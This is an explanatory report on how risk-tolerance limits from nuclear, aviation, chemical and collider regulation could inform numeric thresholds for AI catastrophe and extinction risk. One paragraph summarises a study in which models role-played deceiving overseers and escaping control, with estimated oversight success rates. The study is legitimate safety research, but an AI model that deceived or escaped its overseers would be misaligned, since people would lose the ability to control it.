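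The core damage figure is 200 times higher than the goal of 5 in 10 million for a neighbour's prompt death. The two are consistent if core damage gives the average neighbour no more than a 1 in 200 chance of dying promptly. That chance depends mostly on the containment building and on evacuation, so a plant with weak containment could meet the core damage figure and miss the goal. A second figure, one in a million per reactor-year for large releases of radioactive material, partly addresses this problem.

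In its 1986 statement, the NRC offered the release figure only as a proposed guideline for its staff to examine, so Behrens and Özcan overstate the status of the US figures when they describe both as levels that operators must demonstrate. They also report that France has a stricter limit for core damage, which appears to be 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. If a country had 100 reactors all exactly at the limit, the US figure would mean one damaged core per century on average, and the French figure one per millennium.

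Food regulators also enforce limits on a proxy for harm, but theirs are much easier to check. The US Food and Drug Administration monitors food using acceptable daily intakes for chemicals and maximum limits for pesticide residues, and Denmark applies residue limits that comply with EU standards. An inspector can measure the residue on an apple, while nuclear operators and regulators have to calculate the probability of core damage.

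### UK tolerability limits and ALARP

British regulators use two risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues report that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers a member of the public's annual risk of death from a nuclear plant "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between the two, the risk has to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

The HSE, which developed this approach for nuclear power before applying it more widely, based the upper limit partly on a review of the risks that people accept in common activities such as driving.

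ALARP has a stronger legal basis than the numeric limits because it comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. It requires an operator to adopt each further safety measure unless the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the harm the measure would prevent. The word "grossly" makes this stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test.

Suppose 1,000 people live near a chemical plant, and each has a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of being killed by it, which is inside the middle region. The expected deaths are 0.02 per year, or 0.6 over the plant's remaining 30 years. A new filter would halve the risk, preventing 0.3 deaths. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the filter is worth £600,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a filter that cost £1 million. Under ALARP, if the regulator regards a cost of more than three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate,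 the operator has to install any such filter that costs up to £1.8 million.

Above the upper limit, an operator must reduce the risk or stop, whatever the cost. This would apply if each neighbour's risk were 1 in 5,000. Koessler and colleagues point out that setting two limits, with ALARP between them, therefore separates two decisions that a single limit combines: how much risk is unacceptable regardless of cost, and how much a company should spend to reduce a tolerable risk.

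An operator makes its argument in a safety case that covers all potential hazards. The ONR reviews the safety case, and the operator has to keep it up to date, especially after significant changes to the site. Two plants can comply at different levels of risk, because a measure that is cheap to include in a new design may be very expensive to add to an old one.

The principle has spread to the US nuclear and aerospace industries and to international shipping. Its defenders value it because it gives companies a reason to keep improving after they have met a fixed limit. Critics find it vague, and some argue that it encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. The filter example shows this vagueness, because the decision depends on a multiple of three, and a regulator who chose two or ten would get a different answer. But the vagueness also allows the same rule to cover a laboratory,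 a railway and a reactor.

Limits on individual risk can also depend on who is exposed. In the US, oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons, where people are particularly vulnerable.

### Rocket launches and the trouble with averages

The FAA's limit on rocket launches is the clearest case of a binding number in this group. An operator may launch only if the calculated risk to the public from debris, toxic release and blast combined is at most 100 expected casualties per million launches, where a casualty is a death or serious injury. A country that made 100 launches a year, all exactly at the limit, would expect one public casualty per century.

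An expected number multiplies each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting one person and a 1 in 10 million chance of hurting 1,000 people would therefore each use up the whole launch limit. Some people consider these risks equally bad, but many regulators consider the second worse because a disaster that kills 1,000 people at once can overwhelm hospitals, destroy a community and damage public trust in a way that 1,000 separate accidents do not. Individual risk also doesn't distinguish between small accidents and disasters. If a plant gives each of 1,000 neighbours a one in a million yearly chance of death, it might rarely kill anybody and never more than one person at a time, or it might kill all of them together once in a million years.

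Regulators who want to distinguish these cases set a separate limit on societal risk. The best-known UK example is in the HSE's 2001 guidance, which treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year.

### Drawing an F-N curve

To compare a site with a societal limit, analysts list the accidents that could happen there and estimate how often each would occur and how many people it would kill. An invented chemical plant might have three:

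| Accident | Frequency per year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| Explosion | 1 in 10,000 | 60 |
| Toxic cloud | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

For each number of deaths N, they then add up the frequencies of all accidents that kill at least that many. The frequency F of accidents with 50 or more deaths includes both the explosion and the toxic cloud, so it is about 1.01 in 10,000 per year. This is about half the HSE's figure of 1 in 5,000, so the plant meets it. Plotting F against N gives the F-N curve. Both axes usually have logarithmic scales, because deaths range from one to thousands, and frequencies range from yearly events to ones that nobody expects to see.

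The HSE's criterion is a single point on that graph. To judge the toxic cloud, a regulator has to extend the point into a line, whose slope reflects how averse the regulator is to large disasters. An accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer with a slope of -1, and 100 times rarer with a slope of -2. From the HSE's point, a slope of -1 gives a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year for accidents that kill 1,000 or more, and a slope of -2 gives 1 in 2 million. The invented plant, at one in a million, would meet the first limit and fail the second.

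### How far societal limits differ

For individual risk, many regulators have settled on the same figure of one in a million per year. They have not reached anything like that agreement on societal risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Ehrhart and others, in which the acceptable yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) to 1 in 100 billion (10⁻¹¹). The two ends of that range differ by a factor of 100,000:

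| Regulator and activity | Unacceptable for 1,000 deaths | Acceptable for 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| UK Health and Safety Commission, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in a million per year |
| Swiss Federal Office for the Environment, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in a billion per year | 1 in 100 billion per year |

On these figures, the British commission would just accept a risk 1,000 times the Swiss office's acceptable level. The Swiss level corresponds to one such disaster in about seven times the age of the universe.

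It is hard to tell how much of this gap reflects different attitudes to risk. The British figures cover the transport of dangerous substances and the Swiss ones cover fixed installations and tunnels. A limit that covers more of a country's activity, such as a whole transport system rather than a single tunnel, has to be looser. Comparing the figures properly also requires knowing exactly what each regulator counts as one activity. Limits differ even within Britain, though, where the HSE's criterion for 50 deaths, extended with a slope of -1, is ten times stricter for 1,000 deaths than the transport limit.

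Societal risk limits in other industries vary very widely, so anyone who cites a single limit, whether for a dam or an AI model, is choosing among them.

### Where the numbers come from

Koessler and colleagues find that regulators mainly decide how much risk is acceptable by looking at the risks people already take, copying other sectors, or weighing costs against benefits.

The HSE's review of driving inferred acceptable risk from behaviour. The NRC made a related comparison between nuclear power and coal, "the competing form of generating electricity". The reasoning is that if society already lives with a certain level of danger in return for a certain benefit, it should accept a similar level elsewhere. But drivers choose to drive and get the benefit themselves, whereas a plant's neighbours may not have chosen the risk. People may also tolerate a danger because they underestimate it or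 have no alternative. The coal comparison avoids some of these problems, since both kinds of plant impose risks on their neighbours to produce electricity, but it makes the acceptable risk from nuclear power depend on how dangerous coal is.

Most regulators appear to have reviewed and copied the limits of other industries or countries. This is probably why one in a million per year appears so often as the limit for individual risk, in guidance from the HSE, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Maritime Organization. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for the figure than if each had reached it separately. Aviation's limit of one in a billion spread in the same way. The FAA adopted the intent of the British guidance in 1982 and worked with European regulators in the 1980s to bring their requirements together, and the assumption of 100 failure conditions was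 adopted along with the number. Copying takes little effort and gives companies consistent rules, but a regulator who copies a number also adopts judgements made about a different activity.

Few regulators have systematically weighed harms against benefits, but shipping is a notable exception. Maritime regulators calculated aviation's revenue per death, using revenue as the measure of benefit to society, and applied the same ratio to ships. They chose aviation because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record.

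For example, if airlines earned $500 billion a year and 500 people a year died in accidents (both figures are invented), the ratio would be $1 billion per death. A class of ships that earned $2 billion a year would then be allowed up to two deaths a year. This method gives more valuable activities a larger allowance, which the other two methods do not do directly.

This still relies on copying, since the ratio assumes that aviation balances risk and benefit correctly. Revenue is also a crude measure of benefit, because it includes spending on things customers could easily do without and leaves out benefits to people who pay nothing. Koessler and colleagues consider this omission a key problem for AI, where a fundamental scientific advance might be worth far more to society than any company earns from it. They nevertheless think cost-benefit analysis may be necessary for AI, because its benefits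 may not be comparable with those of any industry whose limits a government could copy.

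## What numbers have been proposed for AI?

Very few people have named a probability of AI catastrophe that governments should treat as too high. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a limit on the probability of human extinction. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has tentatively suggested a range for events that kill at least 1,000 people. Most other figures in this literature are placeholders, invented examples, or estimates of how large the risk is.

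### Russell's limit for extinction

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell starts from an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown of 1 in 10 million per year. He says an acceptable chance of extinction would then have to be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion, presumably also per year.

Russell's starting figure is stricter than regulators' published limits on core damage, which are 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year in the US and apparently 1 in 100,000 in France. If he had started from the US figure and made the same adjustment, he would have allowed a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. His adjustment is small because it makes the limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, while extinction would kill a million times as many people even if a meltdown killed 8,000. His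 figure makes more sense as a ceiling than as a calculated limit, because the right number can hardly be looser than the one for a meltdown.

Russell also compares his limit with the risk he thinks AI poses, but his arithmetic is loose. In the 2025 article he calls AI systems "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", which implies a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 1,000. In February 2026 he compared AI with a European nuclear limit of 1 in 10 million and said the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million", according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). Exceeding that limit by a factor of 10 million would make extinction certain within the year. The multiple works only with a limit of 1 in 100 million, which gives a risk of 10% to 50%.

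The guesses Russell relies on, from executives and engineers, also have no stated time period, so nobody can properly divide them by a yearly limit. But Amodei's 25%, spread over fifty years, would be roughly 600,000 to 6 million times Russell's limit, so Russell's conclusion still holds if the guesses are anywhere near right.

Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, not only extinction.

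### A range for 1,000 deaths

*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), from IAPS, compares Anthropic's first safety policy with the UK government's 2023 guidance, which leaves companies to set the threshold values. To suggest values, it draws on a 2016 survey by Flamberg and others of societal risk limits in various industries and countries. In that survey, the maximum tolerable frequency of events that kill 1,000 or more people ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year.

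The UK's HSE set the loosest figure in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter, although the International Maritime Organization still uses the original for some purposes. The strictest figure was a Czech limit for hazardous facilities, which may be unrealistic for many of them.

Anthropic's policy sorts models into safety levels, each of which requires stronger protections than the one below. Anderson-Samways and colleagues "very tentatively" suggested that the fourth level should apply once a model's risk of causing such an event exceeded a figure in that range. They suggested starting the third level at a figure 100 times lower, because regulators usually set their "broadly acceptable" level about 100 times below their maximum. Events that could kill 10,000 or a million people would need lower figures, and biological and cyber misuse would each need separate ones.

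Anderson-Samways and colleagues apply their numbers to the risk before safeguards, whereas a chemical plant's limit applies to the risk that remains with its safeguards working. If a company chose 1 in 10,000 and its new model carried a risk of 1 in 1,000, the company would have to give the model fourth-level protections, but would not have to abandon it. The proposal therefore sets the point at which a company must act, but not how much risk may remain afterwards.

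The proposed figures also differ by up to a factor of a million. A model with a risk of 1 in a million per year before safeguards would be 100 times below the loosest figure and 10,000 times above the strictest. A company that could choose its own figure would have good reason to choose the loosest. The IAPS team wanted a government body, such as NIST, or an industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum, to standardise the thresholds eventually.

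Even the loosest figure would probably have been stricter than Anthropic's policy at the time. Anthropic had tentatively said that its fourth level would apply once AI became the primary source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took this to mean that the risk from AI would have to equal the risk from everything else. They cite a 2017 estimate that, without AI, the yearly chance of a bioweapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people was above 1%, which is 100 times the top of their range.

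A limit set relative to the non-AI risk also changes whenever that risk does. If advances in biotechnology raised the non-AI risk to 10% a year, the AI risk could rise to 10% before the fourth level applied. If biosecurity improved, the fourth level could apply even though the AI had become no more dangerous. A company could also pick whichever estimate of the non-AI risk suited it. A limit on the absolute increase in risk, such as 0.01 percentage points, avoids these problems.

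Anthropic has since moved further from an absolute limit. When it explained a later version of the policy, it wrote that the previous version had committed it to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. However, from October 2024 the policy contained an exception for cases where rivals were less careful. Anthropic now argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters, and that the world could become less safe if a careful company paused while others continued.

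### Figures that are not limits

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity considered likelihoods but declined to recommend any, and they describe their thresholds in words. For example, a model crosses the threshold for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons when it is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, the scientific literature and technical manuals. To show how a threshold might include a probability, they imagine an AI that speeds up machine-learning research by y% and makes a loss of control z% more likely, but they don't give values for y or z.

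They are more willing to use numbers for severity, and suggest a scale with steps such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100 deaths, continuing into the millions. They want regulators to decide what level of harm is acceptable. They also doubt that the same level would suit every country, because infrastructure damage that a rich country could afford might be catastrophic for a poor one.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a 2025 expert meeting at Oxford, uses percentages to explain how a grid of likelihood and severity works, not to propose limits. In its example, an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious harm might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5%, respectively, might not. The memo doesn't define "serious" or give a period. If "serious" meant 1,000 deaths and the period were a year, the "acceptable" 1% would be 100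 times looser than the loosest limit in the IAPS range.

The Oxford group thought that governments and public deliberation should settle how much risk to accept, perhaps starting from surveys or from the risks people already take. They expected numeric limits to work well for cyberattacks. Organisations already report incidents, and AI will probably cause minor attacks before major ones, so there will be some data. Setting a limit for loss of control is much harder because the possible outcomes vary so widely. An official limit for cyberattacks could therefore come long before one for extinction.

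The "Compton constant" is an estimate of the probability of losing control of advanced AI, not a limit on that probability. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones by having models play four games in which one side tried to deceive or escape and the other tried to stop it. From the results, they calculated that oversight of a system rated 400 points higher, on a scale like the one used in chess, would succeed 52% of the time in a debate game and 9% of the time in a simulated escape. They acknowledge that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. Their results could help someone estimate the risk, but a government would still have to choose how much of it to accept.

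The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist on the US atomic bomb project, where scientists had considered whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) recounts a 1959 interview in which Compton reportedly said he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. Engels and colleagues put the figure at three in 100,000, ten times higher.

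People in charge of real projects rarely claim to have used a limit on the risk of destroying humanity, and the basis for this one is weak. The scientists' analysis had found such a chain reaction implausible but had not given a probability. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, told Kent he suspected that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head".

| Source | Figure | What it is |
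|---|---|---|
| Russell | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year, for extinction | Proposed limit |
| Anderson-Samways and colleagues | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year, for 1,000 or more deaths | Tentative trigger for Anthropic's fourth safety level |
| Anderson-Samways and colleagues | 100 times lower than the figure chosen above | Tentative trigger for the third safety level |
| Koessler and colleagues | X and Y | Template |
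| Raman and colleagues | x%, y% and z% | Template |
| Caputo and colleagues | 1% against 5%, for "serious" harm | Invented example |
| Engels and colleagues | The Compton constant | Estimate of the risk |

### One regulator's limits give two answers

Few numbers have been proposed for AI. A limit from another industry could be applied instead, but the result depends heavily on which limit is chosen. For example, the HSE's limits for individual and societal risk lead to very different thresholds for extinction.

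The individual limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, each person's chance of dying in it would equal the chance of the catastrophe, so this limit would allow a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, or about 1% per century.

The societal limit is 1 in 5,000 per year for an accident that kills 50 people or more. Extended with a slope of -1, it sets the maximum frequency F for an event that kills N people at:

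F = (1/5,000) × (50/N)

For the world's population of about 8 billion, this gives roughly 1 in 800 billion per year, or about 10⁻¹². The table compares the two limits.

| People killed | Individual limit | Expected deaths per year | Societal limit, extended | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
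| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |

The two limits agree for an accident that kills 100 people. For larger accidents, the individual limit stays the same however many people share the risk, while the extended societal limit holds expected deaths at one per century. Extinction would kill 8 billion people, which is 80 million times 100, so the two limits for extinction differ by a factor of 80 million.

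The HSE did not design either limit for extinction. The individual limit keeps any neighbour of a hazardous site from bearing an unreasonable share of the danger, and it works because a site has a limited number of neighbours. It can still fairly describe one person's risk from an AI catastrophe. Someone who considered only their own chance of dying this year might find 1 in 10,000 tolerable, since an American's yearly risk of dying in an accident is about five times that. But across the world's population, that risk averages 800,000 deaths a year, and no government would knowingly license an industry that killed that many.

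The crux is whether that comparison is valid, and Kent argues that it is. He was writing about a particle collider at Brookhaven in the US, which some people feared could produce an exotic form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists had calculated that the chance was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten years and called this safe. With 6 billion people alive, a risk of 2 in 100 million would mean 120 expected deaths. Kent thinks nobody would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, and that a gamble with the same expected deaths is at least as bad because rational people are normally averse to risk.

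The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. A limit like Russell's is acceptable on his view but far too lax on Kent's.

How much stricter depends on the starting point and on how averse people are to large disasters. Kent starts from UK policy on radioactive waste, which he reads as ruling out a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people. Scaling that up to the whole world population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or one in a million billion. That is about 1,000 times stricter than the limit from the HSE's figure, although both start from British policy and use the proportional rule. With a slope of -2, the HSE's figure would give a limit of about 10⁻²⁰ for extinction.

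### Counting people who would never be born

These calculations count only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, takes the most that could be at stake to be all human life from the date of the catastrophe until the sun burns out.

Kent crudely estimates how many lives that is. If Earth had 10 billion people at any time for another billion years, each living 100 years, there would be 10¹⁷ future lives, about 10 million times the number of people alive now. Counting them all equally makes his limit 10 million times stricter, at about 10⁻²² per year. The same adjustment lowers the HSE's extended societal limit from about 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁹.

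Counting future generations does not change the individual limit, which concerns the chance that a hazard kills a particular person, because someone who never exists has no such chance. It therefore widens the gap between the HSE's two answers from about eight orders of magnitude to fifteen.

Kent admits that it is unclear who bears the loss when future people never exist. He suggests the simpler question of whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die, if the planet stayed fit for life. The number of immediate deaths is nearly the same in both cases, so people who answer yes put a high value on future lives. Those who answer no can ignore this step. A government that set a limit on extinction risk would have to take a side, at least implicitly, and Kent did not think anyone knew what most people would say.

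He also discusses comparing an artificial risk with a natural one, which avoids counting lives. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Because some people might survive, the extinction risk from asteroids is about 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion per year. People involved in collider policy discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than 1 in a billion. Russell's range happens to match the asteroid range, although he derives it from nuclear power.

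The test has some appeal because it does not require far more safety than exists in nature. Kent sides with its critics, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not justify those deaths by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes. Asteroid strikes may also be preventable, in which case they are a poor measure of the risk humanity has to accept.

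### Does the comparison with other industries hold?

In public debate, the comparison with other industries rarely involves any calculation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, Russell argues that AI should face the same barrier as aeroplanes and medicines, which nobody may sell until they meet the necessary safety requirements. A government could copy that procedure without copying another industry's number, and most of the objections concern the number.

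One problem is that AI has no obvious unit of activity. The HSE's societal limit for an accident with 50 or more deaths is 1 in 5,000 per year at a single chemical site, so a country with 1,000 sites exactly at the limit would expect one such accident every five years on average. If a regulator treats one AI model as equivalent to one site, the limit is 1 in 5,000 per year, but if it treats all frontier AI as equivalent to the whole chemical industry, the limit is 1 in 5, which is 1,000 times looser. Benthall has a related complaint, that "AI" is too vague to serve as the hazard in a risk calculation at all.

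Narrower limits partly resolve this. A threshold for biological attacks that use a particular model has a clear enough hazard and unit. For extinction, the choice of unit matters less because the total risk from all developers is what counts, and a government would have to divide that total among them.

Another objection is that AI's benefits might be far greater than those of a power station or an airline, so society should accept more risk. Suppose AI saved a million lives a year. That would offset a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 8,000 if we count only people alive today, but only 1 in 100 billion if we count Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives. Large benefits therefore justify a loose limit only if we give future generations little weight or if the benefits also reach far into the future. Kent accepts that they might, since a scientific discovery could save or enable many later lives. But he insists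 that benefits can show only that a risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible.

Caputo and colleagues want regulators to eventually weigh AI's benefits against its harms, but think the benefits are too spread out and too hard to predict for now. Nobody knows how to compare a rise in GDP with deaths from a terrorist attack, for example. Until that improves, they would base thresholds on harm alone. Raman and colleagues think no benefit could justify an "intolerable" risk, but people who value AI's benefits highly can still argue that a given risk is tolerable.

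Frontier AI also lacks a record of failures. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together people from the nuclear, aviation and AI industries to discuss thresholds. According to the OECD's summary, participants raised much the same difficulties as the Frontier Model Forum, and pointed out that people can use frontier AI for almost anything. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it.

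The reply is sound but limited. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the first formal risk analysis of nuclear technology to the engineer Chauncey Starr, who worked on it during the arms race with the Soviet Union. Society can decide how many deaths it would accept before it has an accident record, but it needs a record, or some substitute, to check whether a technology stays within that limit. The lack of a record is therefore a weaker objection to choosing a number than to enforcing one.

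Anthropic's argument about its rivals points to a more serious difference. Cancelling a nuclear plant does not make other plants more dangerous, but if a careful AI company pauses, less careful ones may take the lead, and the total risk could go up. This is a problem for a company that adopts a strict limit alone. It would be much smaller if a government applied the same limit to every developer in its jurisdiction, though foreign developers would remain outside it.

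Finally, limits as strict as Kent's may look impossible to meet. When he considered this objection for colliders, he replied that regulators already use limits of one in a million quite widely, and that more research before the experiment could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on its risk. If a strict policy turned out to be unworkable, governments could reconsider it then. These replies are less reassuring for AI, because the physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think the true risk was zero and AI developers have nothing comparable. A limit of 10⁻¹² would probably work as a ban on any AI system that could plausibly cause extinction, and a government that wanted that result could ban such systems directly.

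The collider does give a reason to choose a number early. A second group of physicists initially wrote that bounds of around 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth still left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it, but as he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiment partly because of their original paper. Nobody had agreed on a limit beforehand, so the experts the laboratory consulted in effect applied their own. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* makes the same complaint about AI, arguing that developers can make safety claims nobody can verify because society has never settled how much risk it accepts. Kent wanted people to debate and agree on limits well before any risky experiment, and wanted the debate to include experts with no stake in the experiment.

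## How could a government arrive at a number?

No government appears to have run a process for choosing an AI risk threshold, so the best guides are research papers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes from existing standards a sequence in which organisations decide how much risk is acceptable before they analyse a system's risks. This order makes sense for governments too, because a government that already had a risk estimate for a popular model would be tempted to choose a limit that the model could meet.

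Koessler and colleagues, Raman and colleagues and Caputo and colleagues each describe part of the process. Combining their advice, and adding a step for dividing the total among developers, gives roughly this order:

1. Choose which harms, period, territory and kinds of causation count.
2. Choose the baseline for measuring added risk.
3. Sort harms by severity and give each level a maximum probability.
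4. Set those probabilities by weighing harms against benefits, the cost of safety measures, and the consequences of error.
5. Divide the total among developers and models.
6. Decide what happens at each level of risk.
7. Publish the result with a date for reviewing it.

A real government would go back and forth between these steps, because it might find, for example, that it had chosen a harm nobody could estimate.

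### What the number covers

Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators may want to start with harms that are easy to measure, such as deaths, while developing measures for harms like discrimination and disinformation. Raman and colleagues point out that people might accept quite different levels of risk if the measure were quality of life instead of lives lost. A cyberattack that cut a city's power for a month might kill few people but ruin the lives of many.

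The period and territory are simpler to choose, and twelve months and the whole world would suit many harms. Deciding which harms a model caused is harder. Lawyers ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's action, but that test is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which contributes a little to a vast number of events. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as one option, counting only direct effects. A limit would then cover harm to users and harm by people who misuse the model, but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. They admit that the boundary is blurry. For example, if hospital software that a model helped to write fails and kills a patient, the government would need a rule for whether that death counts.

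The baseline matters only for dangers that exist without AI, such as biological attacks and hacking. For a danger that AI creates, such as a system escaping human control, Koessler and colleagues propose that the threshold should generally cover the total risk.

For existing dangers, the main choice is whether the baseline includes other AI models. Suppose the limit allows each new model to add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly probability of an attack, compared with the models already available, and each model adds exactly that much. After ten models, the added probability is 1 in 10,000, though every developer has complied. A baseline without frontier AI would show the whole increase. Raman and colleagues call the comparison with existing models a "slippery slope", and they object to it most strongly for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. A company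 can withdraw a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall downloaded copies.

Raman and colleagues still see some value in comparing a new model with its competitors, as long as that is not the only comparison. They recommend studies in which some people attempt a task with the model and others with ordinary tools such as internet search.

A baseline without frontier AI becomes more hypothetical every year. By 2030, nobody will be able to observe how attackers would behave if they had never used a chatbot. A government could address this problem by estimating the no-AI risk once, for a stated year, and publishing the result. It would then have to correct for changes unrelated to AI, such as better vaccines, but companies could no longer choose whichever baseline suited them.

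### Matching probability to severity

Raman and colleagues recommend grading each type of harm on a scale, estimating how likely each grade is, and then identifying the intolerable combinations.

A government could choose a probability for one level of severity and derive the others from it. Suppose it decides that all frontier models in its jurisdiction together may create at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a disaster that kills 1,000 people or more. The figure is invented, and the rest of this section uses it only to show the arithmetic. The limits for larger disasters depend on how much worse the government thinks one large disaster is than many small ones:

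| Deaths, at least | Limit falls in proportion to deaths | Limit falls with the square of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |

The Dutch nuclear regulator's limit on the probability of an accident falls with the square of the number of deaths. According to Koessler and colleagues, the limit is 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills 10 people, and it becomes 100 times stricter each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. At 1,000 deaths, the limit is 1 in a billion per year.

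A government also needs an exchange rate to put different harms on a common scale. At $10 million per life, a typical US figure, $1 billion of damage would get the same severity grade as 100 deaths. A government that doesn't want to set an exchange rate can write separate limits for deaths and damage, but the two limits will still imply one.

### Three trade-offs

Koessler and colleagues identify three judgements behind the level of a threshold. One is how to weigh harms against benefits. UK guidance is often read as ruling out any appeal to benefits once a risk is above the upper limit. Koessler and colleagues think this applies only when somebody uses the threshold, and that whoever defines it should always consider benefits. If companies could also appeal to benefits when using the threshold, they could reopen the question for every profitable model.

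A government must also decide how much the cost of safety measures should matter. It can set a looser limit because safety is expensive, or it can set the limit regardless of cost and consider cost only when deciding how far below the limit a company must go, as under ALARP. The second approach seems better for AI because the cost of safeguards may change quickly, which would soon make a limit based on current costs out of date.

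Finally, a government has to decide how to balance two kinds of error, since a limit can stop a safe model or let a dangerous one through, and reducing one kind usually increases the other. Raman and colleagues describe two tests for a measured increase in ability. The developer can show that the average estimate is below the threshold, or that the upper end of the estimated range is. If the range includes the threshold, they want more testing with a larger sample.

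A government must also choose whether to compare its limit with the central estimate of a model's risk or with the upper end of the plausible range. If the central estimate is 2 in a million and the range runs from 0.2 to 20 in a million, the model meets a limit of 5 in a million on the central estimate but not on the upper end. A government should also avoid counting its caution twice. If it makes the limit ten times stricter to allow for uncertainty, and then requires the upper end of a range that is ten times the central estimate to meet that limit, companies must show a central estimate 100 times lower than the risk the government was originally willing to accept. The government may want that much caution, but it should choose it deliberately.

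### Asking the public

Governments can learn what risk people accept by consulting them, surveying them or bringing a group together to deliberate. The NRC used a public consultation for its nuclear safety goals. Consultations are cheap, but they mostly attract people and organisations that already have a position.

A survey can reach a representative sample, but most surveys on AI don't ask how much risk is acceptable. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), for example, asked people how likely AI is to cause human extinction in the next decade or two, how bad that would be, whether to speed up, slow down or pause AI, and who should manage the risks. Respondents answered the likelihood question on a slider that moved in steps of 1%, so even if the survey had used that slider to ask for an acceptable risk, nobody could have chosen 1 in 100,000.

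*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was about 50%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5% among 1,321 respondents. The Harvard audience chose to attend, and its questionnaire used different wording and answer options, so the gap is weak evidence about the general public's views. Both surveys measured the risk people expect, which can differ greatly from the risk they would accept. For example, someone who expects a 50% chance of disaster may want a limit of zero.

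No survey in this literature appears to have asked a representative sample what probability of AI catastrophe they would accept. A useful survey would probably have to avoid asking for a number directly, since few people have a feel for the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Researchers could instead describe a benefit and a risk, vary the risk at random between respondents, and find the level at which most people refuse. They could also compare the risk with a familiar one, such as driving.

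Caputo and colleagues want public deliberation as well as surveys. A citizens' assembly is one form of deliberation. Organisers choose residents by lottery to resemble the population, and the members hear from experts and advocates over several meetings, then vote on recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly recommended liberalising the abortion law in 2017, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year.

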